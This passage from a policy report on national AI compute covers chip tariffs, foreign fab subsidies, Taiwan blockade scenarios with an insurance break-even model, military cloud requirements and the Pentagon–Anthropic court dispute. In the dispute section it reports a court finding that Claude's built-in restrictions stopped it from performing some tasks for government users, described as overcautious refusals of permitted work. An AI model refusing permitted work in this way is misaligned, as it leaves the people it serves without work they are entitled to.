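It is hard to tell how much the deal changed. NIST credits it with TSMC's extra $100 billion, while Wei mentioned demand from American customers as well as government support. The deal and customer demand probably both played a part. TSMC had already begun speeding up its Arizona fabs because it couldn't make enough chips, but the threat of tariffs gave it another reason to put more of its new capacity there.

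The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, wants the government to abandon chip tariffs altogether. It mainly argues that American companies can't switch to domestic suppliers yet because most of the new fabs are years from opening, so they would have to keep importing chips and either absorb the tariff or pass it on to customers. Data centres would cost more, which could slow the AI industry that the policy aims to support. The tariff would also come during a shortage of memory chips, whose prices rose 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

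ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* estimates that a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips would cost the US economy $58 billion in the first year and $1.6 trillion over ten years. At 50 percent, the ten-year loss would be $4.4 trillion. Exemptions and reductions like those the government has planned would make these losses smaller. The ten-year figures depend on how much domestic production would grow under the tariff, which is very hard to predict. The argument about timing is stronger than these totals, and the government seems to accept part of it, since it has exempted data centres.

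### China, Europe, India and Japan

Other governments have also spent heavily on chipmaking, with mixed results. These are some of the main projects, including two that failed:

| Project | Public money | Process | Planned or actual start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, China | Part of about ¥690 billion in national chip funds | 7 nm and a 5 nm class | 7 nm since about 2022 | In production without extreme-ultraviolet machines |
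| HSMC, Wuhan | Local government funding for a ¥128 billion plan | 14 nm, then 7 nm | Never started | Abandoned by 2021 |
| TSMC and partners, Dresden | €5 billion | 16 to 28 nm | 2027 | Under construction |
| Intel, Magdeburg | €9.9 billion promised | Leading edge | Never started | Cancelled July 2025 |
| Tata and Powerchip, Gujarat | Up to about half of $11 billion from the central government | 28 nm and older | First chips planned for late 2026 | Construction began in 2024 |
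| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto, first fab | Up to ¥476 billion | 16 to 28 nm | Late 2024 | In production |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto, second fab | Up to ¥732 billion under the original plan | 3 nm | 2028 | Under construction |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | About ¥1.7 trillion by 2025, with ¥2.9 trillion planned | 2 nm | 2027 | Working test transistors in 2025 |

China has come closest to making AI chips without foreign fabs. Its three national chip funds have raised about ¥690 billion, or roughly $95 billion, and cities and provinces have added more. Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from buying extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it makes Huawei's AI processors with older machines that print fine patterns in several passes. This takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Even so, Huawei's expected output of AI compute in 2026 is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

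The Chinese programme has also wasted a lot of money. HSMC, a company in Wuhan, promised to make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips, though its founders had little experience in the industry. It ran out of money, pledged its only advanced lithography machine as security for a loan, and closed without producing any chips commercially.

In 2023 the European Union set a goal of making 20 percent of the world's chips by value by 2030, with €43 billion of public and private investment. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors considered this very unlikely, and the Commission's own forecast was 11.7 percent. Intel's plant in Magdeburg would have been Europe's most advanced, but Intel postponed it in 2024 and cancelled it the next year as its losses grew. The €9.9 billion in promised subsidies could not make up for a lack of customers. The main remaining project, TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, will make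 chips for cars and industry, where European demand is strong, but it will not add to Europe's supply of AI processors.

India started with about $10 billion in incentives in 2021 and offered to pay half the cost of approved fabs. A $19.5 billion venture between the mining group Vedanta and the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn collapsed in 2023. Tata's fab in Gujarat, which uses technology from Taiwan's Powerchip, has gone further. Its 28 nm process is more than ten years behind the leading edge and suits chips for cars, displays and power control. India has had more success attracting plants that package and test chips, which cost less and open sooner.

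*Japan* is following two strategies at once. One is to pay TSMC to build fabs at Kumamoto. The first fab began volume production in late 2024, less than three years after construction started, though it makes much older chips than Arizona does. TSMC planned to make chips of about 6 nm at the second, but announced in April 2026 that it would make 3 nm chips there instead, with volume production in 2028. Japan could therefore be making processors suitable for AI about a year after Arizona reaches the same process.

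Japan is trying the second strategy with Rapidus, a new company that aims to start with 2 nm chips. Rapidus has licensed technology from IBM and produced working 2 nm transistors on a test line in July 2025, only three years after its founding. But it has never run a commercial fab, which must make thousands of good wafers a month at a price customers will pay. The ¥2.9 trillion planned for it, about $19 billion, is less than a third of what TSMC will invest in 2026 alone. Wei ranked technology, manufacturing and customer trust above government money. TSMC, as the market leader, has an interest in promoting that view, but it fits the failures in Wuhan and Magdeburg. If Rapidus reaches volume production with a good yield in 2027, that will be the strongest evidence so far that a government can create a new leading-edge chipmaker.

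## What would domestic fabs protect against, and is that worth the price?

A country that builds fabs at home pays extra for chips it could normally buy from Taiwan, and the best reason to do so is that this supply might stop. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, so the main danger is a Chinese blockade or a war. Earthquakes, power failures and export bans on chipmaking materials are smaller dangers.

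US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). Some China specialists told The Washington Times (2026) that this judgement was wrong. A blockade would be easier to start and to call off than an invasion. Senator Tammy Duckworth considers a blockade the likelier move in 2028 and thinks China could present it as a maritime safety measure (Focus Taiwan, *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028*, 2026). Continuum Economics, a consultancy, describes a milder step in which China's coast guard would run a temporary quarantine.

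Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives both war and a total blockade a low probability for now and expects tension to rise gradually. Either would also hurt China. Nearly $1.3 trillion of its trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies study described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026).

### What the world would lose

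Taiwan's share of leading-edge production may be lower than the 92 percent that Akimitsu gives. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* gives the same number, taken from a 2021 industry report on chips made with processes below 10 nm. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* puts the share of high-end chips at 90 percent. Bloomberg Economics uses 62 percent for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), based on 2024 factory capacity. This figure is the newest, but it counts foreign production lines that may not be fully used. It is probably too low for AI chips, since TSMC makes nearly all the leading designs.

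Bloomberg Economics modelled the first year of a war between the United States and China, and of a blockade without one:

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in world GDP | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Fall in US GDP | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Fall in China's GDP | 11% | 8.9% |
| Fall in Taiwan's GDP | 40% | 12.5% |
| *Assumed* fall in output of advanced electronics | 75% outside China | 60% |
| *Assumed* fall in output of other chip-using industries | 65% outside China | 30% |
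| *Assumed* effect on US–China trade | Stops completely | 50% tariffs in both directions |

The war would cost $10.6 trillion, and at the same scale the blockade would cost about $5.9 trillion. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates a similar $10 trillion for a war but only $2.7 trillion for a blockade, according to Vision of Humanity. Rhodium Group's figure for a blockade, well over $2 trillion, measures the yearly economic activity at risk rather than lost GDP. Of that, $1.6 trillion is revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips, on the assumption that a company getting half its chips from TSMC would lose half its sales. Rhodium Group leaves out sanctions, fighting and knock-on effects.

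Bloomberg Economics makes a similar assumption, that output falls in line with the supply of chips. Companies would presumably save scarce chips for their most profitable products, which would reduce the loss. But a missing part worth a few dollars can stop a whole production line. If every chip-dependent industry halted, the war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP. The assumed length of the blockade matters at least as much. Bloomberg Economics models a full year for simplicity but expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

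The highest estimate for the United States, an 11 percent fall in GDP, comes from an industry-commissioned study cited by Tom's Hardware. It dates from 2022, the year Congress approved the chip subsidies.

### Earthquakes, power cuts and export bans

Earthquakes are far more common than blockades and do far less damage. TSMC put its losses from one in January 2025 at about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) and recovered within weeks. By comparison, its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $39 billion (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*). A fab outside the affected area helps after a disaster like this, whether or not it is in the customer's own country. Domestic fabs have accidents too, as the impure gas in Arizona showed.

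Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. A blockade is therefore the most likely cause of a long power failure, which could stop the fabs before they ran out of materials.

Domestic fabs do not protect a country against export bans on materials and may increase the damage. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea, which had some of the largest fabs in the world. The controls worried South Korea because it had so many fabs to supply.

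### When new chips stop arriving

In a blockade, data centres everywhere could keep running their installed chips but would get hardly any new ones or replacements, much like those in a country under an export ban. After a year, the world would have only about 30 percent of the AI compute it would have had if recent growth had continued. Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC could add a little to that.

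Rents would probably rise sharply, since they roughly quadrupled for one popular chip during 2026 while supply was still growing. Suppose one ministry rents 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each, and another owns 1,000 chips that each cost $4,000 a year to run. The first ministry pays about $26 million a year. If rents triple when its contract ends, it must pay about $79 million a year or give up two-thirds of its chips. The second still pays about $4 million, and can rent out idle hours at the higher price. A ministry with three years left on its rental contract is nearly as safe as the owner, if the provider honours the contract. It may even be better off when a chip fails, because the provider can move its work to another machine.

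Owners who planned to expand would have the same trouble getting chips as everyone else. Rents could also rise less than this example assumes. Bloomberg Economics warns that losing Taiwan's fabs could cause a market crash and a slump in AI investment. The largest tenants depend on investors' money and would bid less for chips without it.

For a tax office or hospital that only needs to keep its existing services running, owned chips or a long lease would therefore help more in the first year than a domestic fab. A fab helps those who need more chips, and helps more the longer the blockade lasts.

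### The insurance test

A domestic fab programme resembles an insurance policy, with a certain cost every year and a benefit only if something goes wrong. Judged purely as insurance, it pays when

p × L × s > C

Here p is the probability of a cut-off in a given year, L is the loss it would cause the country, s is the share of that loss the fabs would avoid, and C is the extra yearly cost of making chips at home.

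If a programme cost $10 billion a year and avoided 10 percent of a $1 trillion loss in a crisis, it would save $100 billion. It would therefore break even if the probability of a crisis were 10 percent a year. If it avoided 30 percent of the loss, the break-even probability would be 3.3 percent a year.

These numbers are illustrative but not far-fetched for the United States. A 3.2 percent fall in American GDP, the estimate for a year-long blockade, is about $1 trillion, and the 6.6 percent fall in a war is about $2 trillion. As for the cost, the $39 billion in factory incentives and a $35 billion tax credit for TSMC, spread over ten years, would come to $7.4 billion a year. With C fixed at $10 billion, other losses and shares give these break-even probabilities:

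| Loss to the country | 5% avoided | 10% avoided | 30% avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 40% | 20% | 6.7% |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 10% | 3.3% |
| $2 trillion | 10% | 5% | 1.7% |

A 10 percent chance of a cut-off each year means a 65 percent chance of at least one within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Economics' low estimate. At 3.3 percent a year, the ten-year chance is 29 percent, which a cautious government might believe. The programme is therefore much easier to justify if it can avoid 30 percent of the loss rather than only 10 percent.

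A war would increase L but probably reduce s. The blockade estimate consists largely of damage from missing chips, whereas much of the damage in a war would come from blocked ports, broken trade and falling markets, which a fab in Arizona would not prevent. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the fabs would still avoid 30 percent of the loss in the $2 trillion row.

The test also leaves out some benefits and costs. Fabs add capacity and jobs in peacetime, which offsets some of their extra cost. A government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, just as homeowners do when they insure against fire. But the country starts paying years before the fabs can make any chips, and a crisis could come before then.

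Companies have mostly declined to buy this insurance. American officials gave secret briefings to executives from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and others about the risk of a blockade, Mickle reports. After a briefing in July 2023, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told officials that he slept "with one eye open". Yet Apple and other large technology firms did not substantially speed up their commitments to buy American-made chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that buys domestic chips bears the whole extra cost, while much of the damage from a shortage would fall on other people. That is a good argument for public money, though the companies may also have thought the risk was small.

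### The scarcest step sets the limit

How much of the loss a country avoids depends on how many finished chips it could make, which is limited by the production step where it has the least capacity. If it can make 30 percent of the wafers it needs but package only 5 percent of the chips, it can finish only 5 percent without outside help. The other wafers are useful only if a packaging plant abroad can still take them.

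Suppose the share of the loss avoided equals the share of chips the country can finish. If the loss were $1 trillion, the $10 billion programme would avoid 5 percent of it and break even if the chance of such a loss were 20 percent a year. If another $1 billion a year raised the share of chips the country could package to 30 percent, the break-even chance would fall to 3.7 percent. Spending the same money on more wafers would not reduce the loss any further. The first few domestic chips would do more good than this calculation suggests, because a government could reserve them for its most urgent needs.

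The United States will have too little packaging capacity for its wafers at least until Amkor's Arizona plant opens. President Trump has said he expects the country to have half of the world's chip manufacturing business by 2029. That would be about twice the American share of chip consumption, which the Federal Register order on chip tariffs puts at about a quarter of the world's chips, but making half of the world's wafers would not mean making half of its finished AI chips.

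The Americans also rely on Taiwan to build finished chips into servers. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, has 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' September 2026 article *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's Helios system depends on several Taiwanese companies for packaging and assembly. Some of these partners also have factories elsewhere, so not every supplier is a separate point of failure. According to the same article, American production is unlikely to make a meaningful difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage.

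### Stockpiles, allies and other protection

Stockpiling chips is the quickest alternative to building domestic fabs. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, so even a few months' supply would help carmakers and hospitals. Rhodium Group agrees that stockpiles could soften the effects of a short conflict but sees few alternatives to Taiwan in a longer one.

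AI chips become outdated within a few years, so it usually makes more sense to use them than to store them. An exception is spares to replace chips that fail. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, the owner of 100,000 would need about 5,000 spares to cover one year, which would cost $200 million at $40,000 each. These spares would keep the cluster at full size but would not let it grow. Governments can also store chipmaking materials, though some of the light-sensitive coatings used in fabs expire within months.

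*Buying from several chip designers* gives much less protection than it seems to. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia and AMD, as well as Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed for itself. A ministry that bought all three would still lose its supply if Taiwan were cut off. To spread the risk, a designer would have to prepare a version of its chip for Samsung's or Intel's fabs, which takes a lot of engineering and may produce a slower chip.

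*Production in allied countries* would provide extra capacity without requiring each country to build everything. South Korea already makes most high-bandwidth memory, and Japan expects 3 nm chips from Kumamoto in 2028. Both sources would be valuable in a blockade confined to Taiwan, but a war might disrupt them too. Bloomberg Economics assumes disruption at Japanese and South Korean ports in a war, and estimates that GDP would fall by 14.7 percent in Japan and 23 percent in South Korea. For Europe, Arizona counts as allied production and is far from the fighting, but using it would leave European buyers dependent on American export policy.

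A smaller country can instead try to control a step that others need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's lithography machines. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) point out in *Technological Chokepoints* that such a position can be exploited or disrupted. Controlling such a step gives the country something to withhold if a partner threatens to cut it off, but it also attracts pressure. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China largely because the US government wanted it to. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether controlling a chokepoint gives a country much leverage. Any leverage it does give may prevent a deliberate export ban, but the country would still need another source of chips if a blockade stopped shipments.

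### How 12 countries and blocs compare

Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, presents a study with Joshua Brause that rates countries on two qualities. *Autonomy* is control over AI capabilities, and *resilience* is the ability to sustain them through shocks. Brause and Mulani looked at energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals, and sorted 12 countries and blocs into four groups:

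| Rating | Countries and blocs |
|---|---|
| Fully sovereign | United States, China |
| Partially sovereign | South Korea, Japan, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Beginning to reduce dependence | European Union, United Kingdom |
| Largely dependent | Israel, Singapore, Australia |

"Fully sovereign" overstates the position of the United States, which cannot yet make a complete AI chip. The study itself concludes that no country can escape dependence on others, and lists memory, packaging, minerals processing and energy as gaps for the United States to close. Those are sensible priorities under the bottleneck rule.

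The second group shows why a combined rating can mislead. The Emirates have money, energy and many chips on order, while the Netherlands has a product that every leading-edge fab must buy. But after the Iranian strikes on data centres in the Emirates, Emirati autonomy is probably much greater than Emirati resilience.

### Do American fabs put Taiwan at greater risk?

Many people in Taiwan think of its chip industry as a "silicon shield". On this view, the United States has to protect the island because it can't do without the chips, and China hesitates to attack because it needs them too. If fabs in Arizona could supply most of the chips American companies needed, a president might be less willing to risk a war for Taiwan, and that might make China more willing to attack.

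In the insurance test, building fabs could therefore raise p, the yearly probability of the loss. If a programme avoided 10 percent of the loss but p rose from 2 percent to more than 2.2 percent, the expected loss would be larger than before, even if the fabs were free. If it avoided 30 percent, p could rise to almost 2.9 percent before the expected loss increased. The calculation covers only American losses and leaves out Taiwan, which would bear a higher risk of attack and get little in return.

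Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that TSMC's huge investment could give Washington a stronger economic interest in defending Taiwan and draw it into a war. Goldstein opposes such a war, so he sees this as a reason for caution. But the investment might help deter an attack if Beijing also expected it to make Washington more likely to defend Taiwan.

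Another reply is that the shield never depended on TSMC alone. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that China would have a reason to invade and seize the fabs if TSMC could work with Taiwanese inputs only. But seizing them would be pointless because they need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, which China could not take by force. New fabs in Arizona would not change this. This is a good reason for China not to invade to capture the fabs, but a weaker reason not to blockade Taiwan to force unification. Export controls already deny China the best lithography machines, so the threat of withholding them is now less of a deterrent.

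The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and argues that Beijing's wish for unification does not depend on chips. Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign fabs for their advanced chips. If the article is right, the Arizona fabs have little effect on whether China wants unification. They could still affect whether China expects the United States to fight, which was the original worry.

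The most convincing reply for now is that the United States will continue to depend on Taiwan. Fan's *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. He was more concerned that too little was going into the island's defence. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government is promoting the island as a reliable supplier and offering to share the benefits of its chip industry with partners. Even when TSMC finishes everything it has announced, only about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity will be in Arizona. The worry about the shield would become more serious in the 2030s if the United States also closed its gaps in packaging and memory, which it would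 have to do to make its fabs worth having as insurance.

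## What do armed forces need that a commercial cloud may not provide?

Armed forces depend on Taiwan's fabs as much as other AI users do, but a secure chip supply would meet only some of their needs. They must also protect secrets, keep computing after an enemy cuts their communications, and avoid suppliers who can veto military uses of the software.

| Requirement | Where an ordinary commercial cloud may fall short | Usual remedy |
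|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Customers share buildings and networks, and staff may lack security clearance | Separate classified data centres |
| Operation without links | A ship or headquarters that loses its connection loses the service | Computers that travel with the unit, or a disconnected cloud |
| Trusted hardware | The customer can't check who made or altered the chips | Accredited factories and testing |
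| Priority in a crisis | Other customers have contracts for the same chips | Reserved capacity, or a law that puts defence orders first |
| Freedom of use | The supplier's terms may forbid some military work | Negotiation, another supplier or an open-weight model |

Under the Defense Production Act, the US president has an unusually strong power to make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. An allied defence ministry that rents from the same American company has no such power, so in a crisis the company could serve the Pentagon first.

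### How the Pentagon buys cloud computing

The Pentagon first tried to buy most of its cloud computing from one company, Microsoft, but abandoned that contract after a long legal fight. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract, worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). The contract covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data and runs until 2028, according to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*.

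JWCC lets military units order from any of the four companies on set terms, but having four suppliers doesn't guarantee competition for each order. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) lists a 30-month order for missile defence that Amazon won as the only bidder. Lock-in may explain this, though one order isn't enough evidence to establish that.

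For secret work, the companies run *classified regions*, groups of data centres that serve only the government. These have no connection to the public internet, and only staff with security clearance work there. Users log in over the government's own secret or top-secret networks. Amazon opened the first top-secret region for US intelligence agencies in 2014. Classified regions use much the same technology as the commercial cloud, but new services often arrive later because they need security approval first. The Pentagon can keep its work secret this way without building its own cloud, but it still relies on the companies' engineers.

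The planned successor, now called the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, will have three contracts, according to the contracting site FedOps: one for hyperscalers, one for software and smaller cloud providers, and one for commercial innovators and small businesses. The Pentagon's technology chief, Kirsten Davies, told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the marketplace would give the department more control over spending, MeriTalk reported.

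The successor is probably behind schedule. According to MeriTalk, an official planned in August 2025 to invite bids by March 2026 and choose suppliers early in the fiscal year that began in October. But GovernmentContracts.us' *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026) shows that the Pentagon did not publish a draft description of the work until 19 May.

### Trusted chips and small orders

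An enemy could hide a flaw in a chip during design or manufacture, and tests might not find it. To reduce this risk, a 2012 Pentagon instruction requires military programmes to buy custom-made chips from suppliers the department has accredited. The accreditation scheme grew out of a 2004 agreement with IBM, which made chips for weapons and intelligence agencies in its American fabs. In 2015 IBM handed those fabs to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by Abu Dhabi. Three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes because they cost too much, and the Pentagon lost its main hope of an accredited source for the newest chips.

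The Pentagon couldn't keep a leading-edge fab in business by itself, since military orders make up only about 1 or 2 percent of the chip market. If a fab costs $20 billion, lasts five years and can process 240,000 wafers a year, its cost at full capacity comes to about $17,000 per wafer. If it made only 2,400 wafers a year for the military, the cost would be nearly $1.7 million per wafer. With 50 large processors on a wafer, that is about $33,000 per processor instead of $333. Those 2,400 wafers would still yield 120,000 processors a year, more than most weapons programmes could use.

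A leading-edge fab also needs steady production to find and fix faults in its process, and must buy new tools every few years. Weapons stay in service for decades and often need old chips that commercial manufacturers no longer want to make. The Pentagon has therefore turned to sharing commercial fabs. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make chips for the military within its commercial operations. For AI, however, the Pentagon mostly relies on the same TSMC-made Nvidia processors as other customers.

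### European defence ministries on American clouds

European armed forces that rent from the hyperscalers also depend on companies that answer to a foreign government. In April 2026 the Future of Technology Institute (FOTI), a Brussels think tank, published a study of this dependence in the 27 EU countries and Britain. FOTI's main warning was that the United States could cut off services European militaries use, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns*.

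FOTI searched procurement records, defence ministry websites and national media for cloud contracts with American companies. National security systems in 23 of the 28 countries seemed to rely on American technology, according to an AFP report in Dawn. FOTI rated 16 of those countries high-risk, including Germany, Poland and Britain. Resilience Media reports that the rating went to countries whose defence systems depended directly on American firms, or on technology that might not work independently if access were restricted. Microsoft was the most common supplier, with deployments in 19 countries, according to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

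The study is better evidence of how widespread American suppliers are than of what would happen in a cut-off. A contract with Microsoft may cover office software rather than the systems that direct troops, and public records reveal little about classified systems. The five countries where FOTI found no clear reliance may therefore also depend on American suppliers but disclose less.

The hyperscalers had already responded to such warnings by offering disconnected clouds and promising to contest suspension orders. FOTI's second test for high risk suggests it doubts how long a disconnected cloud would work without American updates. That doubt is reasonable, but a ministry would have months to respond if it lost updates, and might have no time at all if it lost an ordinary cloud account.

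Armed forces also have reasons to use these clouds. RUSI's *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* calls the cloud a strategic asset for governments expanding their defences, and recommends judging each purchase by its risks. *Code, clouds, satellite*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), suggests a stricter rule, that European countries can rely on allies for equipment they could replace but should have operational control of anything an ally could switch off, including defence clouds and AI computing. Under this rule, buying American missiles may be acceptable if their supply is secure and Washington can't disable them.

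### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, Amazon reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the Emirates and started a fire. The next day it confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities there, and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a long recovery because of the physical damage.

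About 60 Amazon services failed in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes how the disruption spread to banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. Cloud companies divide each region into several availability zones, separate sites meant to keep services running if one fails. bne IntelliNews' *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that two zones in the Emirates lost power at once.

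Later in March, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain cloud region again, and the company asked customers to keep moving their work elsewhere. Reuters, cited in The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, described the first strike in the United Arab Emirates as the earliest known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre.

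Iran's Revolutionary Guard reportedly said it attacked the Bahrain site because the US military used it. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it hasn't said whether the attacks affected its work. If the reported motive is true, a country that hosts computing for a foreign military may be attacked in a war it isn't fighting.

The attacks are evidence against keeping all of a country's computing at home, particularly in a small country within range of an enemy. Owning the building would not have stopped the drones. Customers with copies abroad could restart there, unless data-residency rules prevented it. Ukraine prepared for such attacks just before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when its parliament allowed government bodies to store data in foreign clouds, and they moved large amounts abroad. An early Russian missile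 attack hit a government data centre, but the copies abroad were out of reach.

In wartime, a country cannot use computing abroad if its cables and satellite links are down. The foreign operator or its government could also cut off access. A state can protect a small site at home with air defences or put it underground, though this is much harder for a campus that needs hundreds of megawatts.

AI also costs more to back up than ordinary records. A copy of a model fits on a few disks, but running it takes chips. At the $14,000 per chip per year from the earlier ownership example, 1,000 spare chips would cost $14 million a year, while 100 for the most urgent work would cost $1.4 million. An armed force could reasonably keep the smaller reserve at home in case network links fail, and also store copies of its data and models in an allied country.

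### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The last requirement, freedom of use, led to a court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could select a target and fire without a human decision.

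That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

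Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington.

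The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. A month later, an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against it by two votes to one:

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 power covering national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
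| Does a supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Unlawfully late | Soon enough, given the urgency |
| Result | Designation struck down, along with the wider bans | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings can coexist because the laws define the risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's reasons for acting and how much control Anthropic has over a model the military is already using.

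*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is installed. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut down a model during an operation, but later argued that it might corrupt an updated version. The D.C. Circuit took the risk from updates seriously, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using an old one forever. An installed model therefore has the same weakness as an owned AI chip, because the owner still needs the supplier for the next one.

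The Pentagon's main argument is that an elected government should decide which lawful military operations to carry out, and that no supplier should be able to veto them. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), the D.C. Circuit majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, leaving the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier with control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute think tank, filed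 a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit case.

Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It had stated its limits openly in its contracts and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Lin's order also weakens the Pentagon's examples. One set of refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which a public health agency was using, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

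The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at saboteurs and that it didn't cover honest contract limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn the law into a means of coercing suppliers.

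The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing a supplier that accepts its terms, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. Its case for punishing a company that refuses them is much weaker, especially when it tries to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to defence. The D.C. Circuit's ruling takes a middle position by letting the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them.

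That exclusion remains in force, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

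So far, the US government has set the terms for its own purchases, mainly because it could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many others had never raised its concerns. But the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing a model already built into military systems takes time. A smaller country's armed forces would have less bargaining power because they are less valuable customers and can't threaten an American company with American procurement law. Owning the data centre wouldn't change the terms of someone else's model, so these forces would also need an open-weight model whose licence allows military use, or a model of their own.

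## Can a country rent now and build later without getting stuck?

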